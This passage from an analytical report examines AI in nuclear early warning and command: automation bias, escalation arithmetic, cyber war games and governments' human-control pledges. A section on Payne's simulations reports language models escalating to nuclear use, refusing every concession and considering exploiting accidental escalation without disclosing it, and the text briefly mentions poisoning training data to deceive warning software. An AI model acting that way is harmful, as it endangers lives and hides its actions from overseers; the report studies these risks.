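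Hruby and Miller describe how AI can fail badly in conditions its training did not cover, which engineers call brittle failure. A system that follows written rules fails when no rule fits the situation, while one that learns from data may give a confident but wrong answer. Even a correct detection can mislead without political context. The four missiles the Soviet Union fired in March 1980 were real, and deciding that they were not an attack required some idea of why it would fire them.

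An enemy could also try to deceive the system by corrupting its training data or sending signals designed to make the software misclassify them. A rival has little reason to fake an attack that might provoke a nuclear strike on itself, but a third country or a terrorist group might want the two countries to fight. A rival could also use deception to hide a real attack, or cause so many false alarms that officers stopped believing them. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had recognised the June 1980 data as false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed.

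Wainstein and colleagues thought that jamming or deceiving the radars of the 1960s would itself have been a sign of attack. People may notice such signs, but an automated system would need a rule for interpreting them. If the rule treated interference as evidence of an attack, a technical fault or a solar storm could bring the system closer to launching.

### Automation bias

A person who reviews a machine's warning can act as a second detector only if they judge the evidence independently. Experiments in other fields show how often people fail to do this. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to point out a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something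 that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

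Warning officers differ from students and radiologists because they train specifically for false alarms, work in teams and know that a mistake could be catastrophic. These percentages therefore can't predict how often officers would accept a false warning of attack, but they do show that expertise is not a complete defence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) adds that people may lose skills as they rely more on machines. Hruby and Miller also describe the opposite mistake of trusting AI too little and ignoring a correct result.

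A more reliable machine could therefore make the system less safe. Suppose a machine raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000 and sceptical officers catch 99% of them, so that one gets through every million days on average. If a better machine raises a tenth as many false alarms, but officers trust it so much that they accept 65% of them, more than six times as many will get through. The 65% figure comes from the student experiment and is probably too high for trained officers, but the new system would be worse than the old one if officers accepted more than 10%. Officers would need regular practice with convincing false alarms to stay sceptical.

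### What the United States uses and plans

American officials describe AI as support for human decisions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". The defence law for fiscal year 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

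According to the Federation of American Scientists' account of its 2025 workshop, the United States already uses rule-based AI to combine data from several command centres for early warning, and is probably exploring machine learning. Participants did not know whether the country was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. They thought much of the nuclear command system was too old to run modern AI, which leaves time to set limits before engineers replace the system.

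The Defense Innovation Unit's plan to combine warning data dates from September 2026, but the defence analysts Scharre and Depp said that year that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, planning and office work in the Pentagon's use of AI. They also said AI was helping to protect nuclear command systems from cyberattacks. Participants at the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American standard for judging a proposal to add AI to nuclear command, or for comparing it with other ways to give the president more time.

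## How fast launch decisions on both sides can destabilise a crisis

A false alarm is most dangerous when both sides are frightened. In a serious crisis, each government watches the other's forces and has to guess whether an attack is coming. If either side gets faster at detecting attacks or launching weapons, both have to reconsider how safe it is to wait.

### Reciprocal fear

A common illustration is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

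Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small initial chance of attack between two rational governments could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each allowed for the other's fear. Suppose each government starts by seeing a 5% chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own. In each round of reasoning, it adds to that 5% another 80% of the estimate it attributes to the other. Its own estimate rises to 9%, then to about 12%, and levels off at 25%. If each government adds 90% instead, the estimate levels off at 50%.

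This arithmetic assumes that a government becomes steadily more likely to strike as its fear grows. But a calculating government would strike only once its fear passed the point where attacking looked better than waiting. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this point the "critical risk". He noted that each side's fear affects the other's most when both critical risks are low. If a rival would attack only once it was 90% sure of being struck, a rise in its fear from 5% to 9% gives the other side no new reason to expect an attack.

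### How fear changes the decision to strike

The earlier retaliation formula already allowed for a government that expects to lose something by waiting. To tie that loss to fear of the rival, let *w* be the attacker's estimate of the chance that its rival will strike first if it waits. If being struck first costs *L*, the same as suffering retaliation, the expected loss from waiting is *wL*. With *r* and *G* still the chance of retaliation and the gain from an unanswered attack, striking looks better than waiting when

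*r* < (*G* + *wL*) / (*G* + *L*)

With *G* at 1 and *L* at 20, the threshold is 5% when *w* is zero, 29% when *w* is 0.25 and 52% when *w* is 0.5. It rises because waiting becomes more dangerous, even though the attacker has no more to gain.

Solving the same condition for *w* gives Ellsberg's critical risk:

*w* = *r* − (1 − *r*)*G* / *L*

A government would strike only if it was about 90% sure that an attack was coming when *r* is 90%, but would strike if it was 5.5% sure when *r* is 10%. Ellsberg warned that if one side's retaliatory force was extremely vulnerable, a first strike could look to the other side like a rational response to the very ambiguous signs of attack that any warning system occasionally produces.

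### Why automation pulls both ways

Automation raises *r*, the chance of retaliation, which discourages an attack. But it can also raise *w*, because the rival may fear that the system will fire by mistake. In this example, each percentage point added to *w* raises the threshold by about 0.95 points. Automation therefore strengthens deterrence only if it raises *r* by more than it raises the threshold.

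If a state's people would retaliate 50% of the time and a machine raises that to 90%, the rival's fear of being struck would have to grow by 42 percentage points to cancel the benefit. If people would already retaliate 90% of the time, the same machine adds only eight points, and an increase in fear of just over eight points would cancel that gain. The second state would still deter its rival easily in most circumstances, but with less margin than before.

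The risk of an accidental launch alone is unlikely to frighten a rival much. A 2% chance of one during a crisis would raise the basic threshold only from about 5% to 7%. The rival may worry more about why the owner has switched the machine on. A government planning a first strike would also want it running, in case retaliation killed its leaders. The rival has no easy way to check an owner's claim that the machine is on purely for defence.

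A rival that fears an automated retaliation system will misfire has little reason to attack if the attack would trigger the system anyway. It might do better to limit its own military activity and avoid anything that looks like a launch. That would be harder with a system triggered by warning than with one that waits for nuclear explosions, because a missile test or a conventional missile attack could trigger a false warning.

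### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that retaliation would hurt the attacker as much as being struck first. In practice, the attacker might destroy many of the rival's weapons before they could fire. Ellsberg thought that, under typical conditions, a country would be better off striking first than striking second. If *k* is the share of *L* that the attacker would still suffer from retaliation, striking looks better than waiting when

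*r* < (*G* + *wL*) / (*G* + *kL*)

The table shows how much this changes the result, again with *G* at 1 and *L* at 20.

| Believed chance of being struck first | Retaliation needed to deter, if striking first does not reduce the damage | Retaliation needed to deter, if striking first halves the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 14% | 27% |
| 25% | 29% | 55% |
| 50% | 52% | 100% |

In the bottom right-hand cell, striking is only as bad as waiting, even if retaliation is certain. AI that helped an attacker find mobile missiles would make this worse by reducing both the chance and the potential damage of retaliation.

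Ellsberg used the same reasoning against a plan to put unprotected American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. Soviet forces could destroy the missiles in a surprise attack, so they would add little to America's ability to retaliate. But they would make an American first strike much more destructive. Soviet leaders would therefore have more to lose by waiting and might also think an American attack more likely, so missiles meant to strengthen deterrence could weaken it.

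The formula also gives a government only two choices, striking or waiting, but real governments can put forces on alert, move their leaders, call the rival or prepare to launch on warning. Leaders also do not share a single estimate of *w*. Schelling observed that a quick decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies the staff have finished and how forcefully particular advisers argue. Finally, the formula includes retaliation as the only drawback of starting a nuclear war, although many leaders would hesitate to kill millions of people even if they expected no retaliation.

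### When two warning systems react to each other

Suppose State A's satellites wrongly detect a missile launch during a crisis. While officers check the report, A moves its mobile missiles out of their garages and gets its bombers into the air to make them harder to destroy. State B sees the missiles and bombers moving but doesn't know about the false alarm, so it sends its submarines to sea and puts its own missiles on alert.

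A's analysts then detect B's alert and may take it as confirmation of the original report. But B was only reacting to A, so its alert is not independent evidence. This mistake makes A's next alarm more convincing. With the single detector described earlier, an alarm has a 1% chance of being real when the daily chance of attack is one in a million. If B's alert convinces A's leaders that the daily chance of attack is one in 1,000, they will think the same alarm is 91% likely to be real.

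Each government must also decide how sensitive its warning system should be. According to Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, such a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and for a given budget, reducing one error generally increases the other. A frightened government will probably accept more false alarms to reduce the risk of missing an attack. Its rival will then see more alerts and have more reason to make its own warning system more sensitive.

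Whether the cycle fades or grows depends on how strongly each side responds. If each response is 80% as large as the move before it, the tenth is about a tenth the size of the original precaution. If each is 20% larger, the tenth is about six times the size. A government creates the second pattern if it instructs its officers or software always to stay one step ahead.

Speed makes such a cycle harder to stop, even if the sensors are just as accurate, because people have less time to find the original mistake. Suppose officers have a 50% chance of discovering it in any given hour. If each response takes six hours, there is less than a 2% chance that the mistake will go unnoticed until the rival first responds. If software cuts the response time to six minutes, the two sides can respond to each other ten times in an hour, and there is a 50% chance that nobody will have found the mistake at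 the end of that hour.

Leaders may also find it hard to tell when to stop. Schelling described the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper as a person moves down it, where nobody can be sure how much another step adds to the risk of slipping. Automation on just one side can destabilise a crisis, because a leader who pauses to investigate may find that the other side's forces have already moved to a higher alert.

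### Conventional strikes and lost contact

A conventional war could start the same process by damaging systems that conventional and nuclear forces share, an overlap specialists call entanglement. An attacker might disable a satellite because it helps defend against conventional missiles, or bomb a headquarters because it directs the air force. If the satellite also watched for nuclear missiles, or the headquarters also passed on nuclear orders, the country under attack would have to judge whether a nuclear strike was coming.

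Acton argues that the vulnerability of these shared systems raises the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) cites his work but considers the question unsettled, because entanglement might also steady a crisis by making the two sides depend on each other's restraint. Schneider also argues that much of the literature makes unfounded assumptions about what cyberattacks can do and how nuclear decision-makers would respond to them.

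Loss of contact is particularly easy to misread. On a given day in a conventional war, there might be a 10% chance that ordinary attacks cut a command post off from the leadership, and a 1% chance of a decapitation strike, which would certainly cut it off. If contact failed, the chance that a decapitation strike had occurred would be only about 9%, so officers who treated silence as proof of one would usually be wrong.

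Perimeter's requirement for nuclear explosions gives some protection against this mistake. Under a looser trigger like North Korea's, a conventional strike on a shared headquarters could lead to a nuclear launch even if the attacker did not know the building had a nuclear role.

Cyberattacks create further confusion because they leave no crater to examine. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, warns that cyberattacks on NC3 could cause organisational breakdown, confused decisions and miscalculation in a crisis. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that such attacks could weaken deterrence during a contest of nuclear brinkmanship and make war more likely. This is partly because an attacker who has broken into the rival's network will think *r* has fallen, but cannot reveal this without letting the rival repair the flaw. The rival still thinks *r* is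 high, so each side may expect the other to back down.

### War games about attacking a rival's command system

In 1987 Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, warned that the superpowers might fear for their command systems so much that they would "take seriously the need to strike first". In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested a modern version of this idea in a wargame with 580 players on 115 teams. The players included military officers, officials, academics and students at places such as the US Naval War College, Stanford and Sandia National Laboratories. About 16% said they had nuclear expertise.

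Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in the disputed territory and declared that it now ruled there. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to four conditions. Some teams had a cyber exploit that gave them access to the neighbour's NC3 and was very likely to stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown period. Some learned that the neighbour had the same access to their own NC3. Others had both the exploit and the vulnerability, or neither.

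| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9% of teams did in the second. Vulnerability did not push teams into striking first, the outcome Carter had feared. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it had made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

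Overconfidence, which lowered teams' estimates of *r* in the formula, encouraged attack more than fear, which raised their estimates of *w*. In the second scenario, 82% of teams that had the exploit but were not vulnerable themselves used it, as did 92% of those that were also vulnerable. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. In that scenario, 43 teams described attacks on the neighbour's nuclear capability, and all but four of these relied on a cyberattack. Nineteen combined it with other methods, such as air strikes.

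Many teams responded to vulnerability by turning to pre-delegation or automation to ensure they could still retaliate. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces" as a warning to the neighbour. Another authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3. If a real government did that, and its rival used a cyber exploit against its NC3, believing this was less provocative than bombing, the result could be a nuclear war that neither side had expected.

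The experiment had no live opponent, so it could not show whether one team's alert would have prompted the other side to attack. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber exploit unrealistically powerful to create a worst case, and they doubt that such a tool could exist unless the target's command system was highly centralised and had few backups. If the teams were divided about evenly, 21% is only about six teams and 11% about three, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The neighbours were equally strong, and none of the players faced real consequences.

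### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. They had 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

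Payne counts tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. This may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons, because he includes every action at or above that level of escalation, including threats to destroy cities, which appeared in 76% of games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the simulation randomly replaced it with a more extreme one.

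Payne added these accidents to represent technical failures, unauthorised actions and misunderstandings. Each action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe than intended, depending on how high the model judged the risk of miscalculation. Only the side responsible knew it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86% of games. Some models then considered exploiting the mistake because they expected the opponent to see them as more willing to take risks. This suggests that a state whose automated system malfunctioned might not hurry to explain what had happened.

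Threats usually failed to calm the opponent, which reduced its level of escalation after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. The models never chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. Credible threats did not guarantee caution either. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, but the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended after seven. When GPT-5.2 played itself, each side also found the other highly credible, but that game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

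GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six open-ended games. Payne warns that a model may seem restrained in one test and behave much more aggressively in another. But the deadline was a number of turns after which the side with more territory won, so the result shows how the model reacted to approaching defeat, not how well it made decisions in a few minutes. Payne also notes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them.

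The rules of the game encouraged escalation. A side gained territory by choosing a more aggressive action than its opponent. A large enough lead ended the game at once, so a model that won with a nuclear attack did not face retaliation on the next turn. Under the instructions for the first-strike scenario, the side that struck first would probably survive, and failing to act would mean certain destruction. This implied a very high *w* and a low *r*, so striking was close to the logical answer. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in this scenario.

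Payne ran only 21 games and does not claim statistical confidence in every result. Newer versions have since replaced the models he tested, as he expected. He also had no human players to compare them with. In the cyber war games, 9% of human teams used nuclear weapons, but they faced different rules and a different crisis, so comparing that figure with his 95% does not show how much more aggressive the models were.

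No state is known to be planning to let such models decide on nuclear use, and Payne writes that nobody proposes it. He is more concerned that militaries will use them in a crisis to choose targets, draft messages or assess how far a rival might escalate. A leader who receives one model's confident forecast may have little time to find out that another model would have given a different answer.

### How AI could steady a crisis

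Some scholars expect AI to make crises safer. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument that better systems could warn of an attack earlier and more accurately, giving leaders time to consider their response. Better information could also reassure a government that no attack was coming. In the earlier example, reducing *w* from 25% to 5% would lower the threshold for deterrence from 29% to about 10%.

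Speed can also help people catch errors. In the example with six-minute responses, if software also let officers investigate ten times faster, the chance that the mistake would go undetected through ten responses would drop from 50% to about one in 1,000. The effect of AI depends on whether governments use it mainly to check warnings or to react to them.

Images showing that a rival's missile launchers are in their garages may reassure a government, but they also show where to aim. The rival may fear losing the launchers and move them, which would look like preparation for war. Better information is more likely to calm both sides if the government that has it cannot quickly use it to attack, or if both sides have enough weapons that would survive an attack.

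Doubt about AI may also restrain leaders. A president might refuse to risk a country's survival on software that seemed to have found every enemy submarine, or hesitate to attack a rival whose own AI might work better than expected. The cyber war games give this some support, since teams that doubted their own command systems were reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

But players did not apply that doubt evenly. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability used almost the same uncertain language, yet players tended to trust their weapon and play down the weakness in their own system. Leaders could make the same mistake with AI, particularly if the agency that built a targeting system also told them how well it worked. Some of the teams that worried about their command systems responded by planning to let machines or junior commanders launch.

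## Protecting retaliation without faster launch

A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate can make its forces and command system harder to destroy, which strengthens deterrence without shortening anyone's time to decide. It can also lower the risk of a mistaken launch by waiting longer before it fires, and it can agree with rivals on what machines may do. Some of these measures help a state even if no other state adopts them, but others could leave it worse off if its rival cheats.

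### Forces that can survive an attack

Submarines at sea let a government wait before retaliating, but keeping them there is expensive. Britain needs four missile submarines to keep one on patrol, because the others may be in repair or training. Such a small fleet is also vulnerable, because an attacker who found the one boat on patrol might eliminate the whole deterrent.

States can hedge by adding a second kind of survivable force. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 Lawrence Livermore report that recommends mobile land-based missiles for the United States, in case AI and better sensors expose its submarines. If AI gave an attacker a 10% chance of finding all the submarines and an independent 10% chance of finding all the mobile launchers, the chance of finding both would be 1%. But if a single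 advance in AI exposed both, that chance could be as high as 10%, in which case the second force would add no protection.

Mobile missiles also need land and public consent. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter. Many residents objected to the loss of land and water, and President Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981.

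Some mobile missiles can still be launched quickly. India now stores some of its Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which lets crews keep the warheads attached while the launcher moves. Su and colleagues report that some analysts see this as a step towards launch on warning, even though India promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Keeping missiles ready to fire on the road makes them harder to destroy, but it also removes a delay during which someone could stop an unauthorised or mistaken launch.

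### More ways to give the order

For a state with submarines, protecting the chain of command may be the better investment. The state could keep more command aircraft in the air, send a successor out of the capital during a crisis, or build radio links that share no equipment with existing ones. But aircraft and crews wear out under continuous use, and with extra successors, two people could both believe they were in charge and send conflicting orders in a nuclear crisis. After a gunman wounded Reagan in March 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was "in control here", although three people were ahead of him in the line of succession.

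AI could defend the network by spotting intruders, or reroute an order when a link failed. Neither task requires giving a machine any say in the launch. But the software could become a weakness shared by every route. In the earlier example with 20 independent paths, an attacker who had a 90% chance of blocking each one had a 12% chance of blocking them all. If rerouting cut the chance of blocking each path to 80%, the chance of blocking them all would fall to about 1%. If the routing software also had an 11% chance of failing everywhere at once, the gain would disappear. Engineers could limit this risk by keeping a few old radio links that the software cannot access.

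A rival cannot inspect these links without learning how to attack them, but the owner gains from a stronger command system even if no one else can verify it. The rival may still worry that the owner is preparing to fight a nuclear war, particularly if the new command posts appear during a crisis.

### Giving up launch on warning

A president could order planners to stop preparing the option of launching before enemy warheads land. The change would cost almost nothing, but a rival could not see it, and a later president could reverse it in minutes. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls for the nuclear powers to move away from prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. India has sponsored a UN resolution since 1998 that urges states to take weapons off high alert, according to *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop"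 AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026).

Defenders of launch on warning reply that missiles left in their silos may be destroyed, and that an attacker has less reason to strike silos it expects to be empty when its warheads arrive. These objections are serious for a state that keeps most of its weapons at fixed bases, but weaker for the United States. If each of its 400 silo missiles carried one warhead, five submarines with 20 missiles each and four warheads per missile would carry as many. An attacker who aimed two warheads at every silo would also have to use 800 warheads to destroy 400.

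Taking missiles off alert, or de-alerting them, goes further by making a quick launch physically impossible. Technicians might lock a switch inside each silo, or remove the warheads and store them elsewhere. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American strategic bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles that were due for retirement. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced that about 500 Soviet land-based missiles would also come off alert. They did this without a treaty or inspections, although relations were unusually good and many of the missiles were about to be scrapped anyway.

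The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that a crisis could start a race to put them back on. Suppose two states store their warheads separately from their missiles, and each can refit 20 missiles a day. If State A starts first and State B notices five days later, A has 100 missiles ready and B has none. B's warheads may be in only a few depots, which would be much easier to destroy than hundreds of silos. B therefore has reason to start refitting at the first sign of trouble, and A may think B is preparing to attack.

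De-alerting measures that are easier to verify also take longer to reverse. A switch locked to prevent launch can be unlocked in hours, so neither side can gain a long head start, but satellites cannot see whether it is locked. Inspectors or satellites could more easily confirm that warheads had been removed from silos, but putting them back takes longer and gives whichever side starts first a bigger advantage. Submarines at sea make this less dangerous, because a state that has them can still retaliate after losing the depots where its removed warheads are stored. The safest candidates for de-alerting are therefore the silo missiles of states that keep other weapons ready and well hidden.

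Some states are moving toward launch on warning instead. Su and colleagues quote Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese missile officer, as saying that China can retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons land. They also cite reports that India has been negotiating to buy long-range warning radars from Russia.

### What governments have promised about human control

On 29 July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes this wording as French and British policy. It also quotes a statement from Xi Jinping and Joe Biden's meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, in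 which China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

"Informing" a decision includes assessing warning data and preparing advice, so the 2022 promise limits what machines may do before the president chooses, whereas the 2024 statement covers only the choice itself. A system that assessed an attack with no human involvement would probably break the 2022 promise but could comply with the 2024 statement.

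American law is also narrower than the 2022 promise. The defence law for fiscal year 2025 protects the human role in carrying out a president's decision, but it does not limit how much the president may rely on a machine when making it. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed denying federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Their bill, which also dealt mainly with the launch, died in Congress.

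Russia has made no equivalent public promise. Western studies cited by Su and colleagues found that Russian experts broadly agree that people should remain central to nuclear decisions. Su and colleagues say this appears to match Russian military thinking in the near term. But the experts' views do not bind the government, and a retired Russian general claims that Perimeter can operate automatically.

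Pakistan joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing a document that calls for human control over nuclear decisions, issued at a 2024 international summit on military AI. India told the UN on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". By contrast, North Korea's 2022 law provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike, although people would probably carry it out. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, which makes a detailed public promise about controlling them difficult.

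### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command. It demands human control and oversight of NC3 and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that AI will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons by itself.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to the Singapore research school RSIS (2026). No nuclear-armed state voted for the text. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* recorded the earlier committee vote as 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Central African Republic was not among the opponents in that vote.

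France and Britain voted against a resolution that approvingly quoted their own policy, so they probably did not object to human control itself. They may have objected because the resolution covers the whole command system, not just the launch decision, and asks governments to tell international forums how they put human control into practice. Governments that keep these systems secret might reject those demands even if they had no interest in automated launch.

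The American position is slightly clearer. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States also opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, warning that it could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare considers the vote on nuclear command consistent with that outlook, but the American explanation he quotes was for the companion resolution. TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* reports that Japan abstained on the nuclear text because it wanted a balance between AI's opportunities and its risks.

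Resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, but it is unclear whether states voted on a new text. They did vote on a related text about weapons that choose their own targets, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* describes wide support for it. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, the American delegation said in October 2026 that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

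Talks on conventional autonomous weapons ended in November with a promise of further discussions over the next two years. About 100 countries had backed regulation, but Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among its opponents. The talks did not cover nuclear command, but they suggest that binding rules there would be hard to negotiate. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) finds similar limits in resolution 80/23 and attributes them to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

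### Whether the US–China dialogue covers nuclear command

The United States and China have been more willing to discuss AI with each other. They announced an AI dialogue in September 2026, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that earlier summits that year produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. Public accounts do not show that the dialogue includes nuclear command.

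After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that the two had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the Chinese news agency's account, in which Xi said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions nuclear weapons, though a nuclear launch is plainly a major military action. Bessent's wording would still allow AI to assess warnings and recommend a response.

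Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day. *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the three promised in a joint declaration to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Its summary of the declaration mentions no commitment on AI. The talks could still become useful, because an agreement between only Washington and Beijing would leave out Russia, which built Perimeter. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) thought before the meeting that it was unlikely to produce major agreements.

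### Making human control mean something

Governments have not agreed on which actions a person must control. A government might put a person "on the loop" rather than in it, able only to stop an action that a machine would otherwise take. The automatic design that Soviet planners abandoned would arguably have kept leaders on the loop, since they could have sent an order to stop. The meaning of NC3 also varies between countries. Su and colleagues note that in China the term refers mainly to command software, while the American definition includes a much wider set of facilities and functions.

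Human approval can also involve very little human judgment. Suppose an AI system reports an incoming attack and recommends a response, and the president approves it a few minutes later without knowing how the system reached its conclusion. A person has decided to use nuclear weapons, as the 2024 statement requires, but has based the decision almost entirely on the system's output. This concern has become more practical as militaries use more AI. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

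Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "insufficient". He proposes regular reports by military officials, independent audits and automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Su and colleagues recommend safety standards, reliability testing and talks in which governments name the specific features of AI that worry them. The table shows how such rules might work, including some based on past false alarms.

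| Rule | How it might work | Main drawback | What a rival could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum decision time | No valid launch order until a set time after the first warning | Silo missiles may be lost | Very little, since the rule is in codes and procedures |
| Independent confirmation | Two kinds of sensor must report the attack, with no shared data or software | An enemy could delay retaliation by jamming one of them | That the sensors exist, but not that both must agree |
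| Limits on AI in warning | Officers assess the original data before they see the machine's conclusion | Assessment takes longer | Almost nothing, since software is easy to change |
| Firebreaks | No machine can pass a launch order to the forces without a separate human action | A fault could block a genuine order | A demonstration, but not the system in use |
| Reports and audits | Officials disclose how they use AI, and outside experts check | Disclosure could reveal weaknesses | That a report exists, but not that it is complete |

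A minimum decision time could prevent more errors than any other rule in the table. Suppose officers recognise half of the remaining false alarms every five minutes. About 38% would still be undetected after seven minutes, compared with less than 2% after 30 minutes. But a 30-minute rule would also prevent the United States from launching its silo missiles before a Russian attack landed, so adopting it would in practice mean giving up launch on warning. A shorter minimum would keep that option but prevent fewer errors.

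The same trade-off applies to independent confirmation. If a state will launch only after both satellites and radar detect an attack, it must decide what to do if an enemy destroys the radars. Treating their loss as confirmation could turn a conventional strike into a nuclear war. If the state instead waited for nuclear explosions before launching without radar evidence, its silos would be at risk, but its weapons at sea could still retaliate.

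The first four rules are worth following even if no rival can verify them, because they protect a country from its own mistakes. If the United States required independent confirmation of an attack, it would be less likely to start a war after mistaking reflected sunlight for a missile launch, even if Russia secretly ignored the same rule. An unverified rule reassures a rival much less, because the rival can't be sure the other side follows it. To provide that reassurance, a government must offer something more visible, such as inviting observers to an exercise in which officers reject a false warning.

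Audits can also help without giving a rival access to the warning system. In 1980 two senators investigated NORAD's false alarms, and Congress's audit office later examined the repairs. Both inquiries found faults without publishing every detail of the system. Similar audits could check whether officers still see the original sensor data and how often they disagree with AI. The findings might not persuade Moscow or Beijing, but they could stop a president from relying on software that had failed its tests.

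### Agreements not to attack command systems

States could also agree not to attack each other's nuclear command systems during a conventional war. This would address the fear of decapitation more directly than a rule about who approves a launch. There are a few partial precedents. In a 1971 agreement, Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately if they detected signs of interference with their missile warning systems that created a risk of nuclear war. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance. It did not protect command posts in general, and it expired in February 2026.

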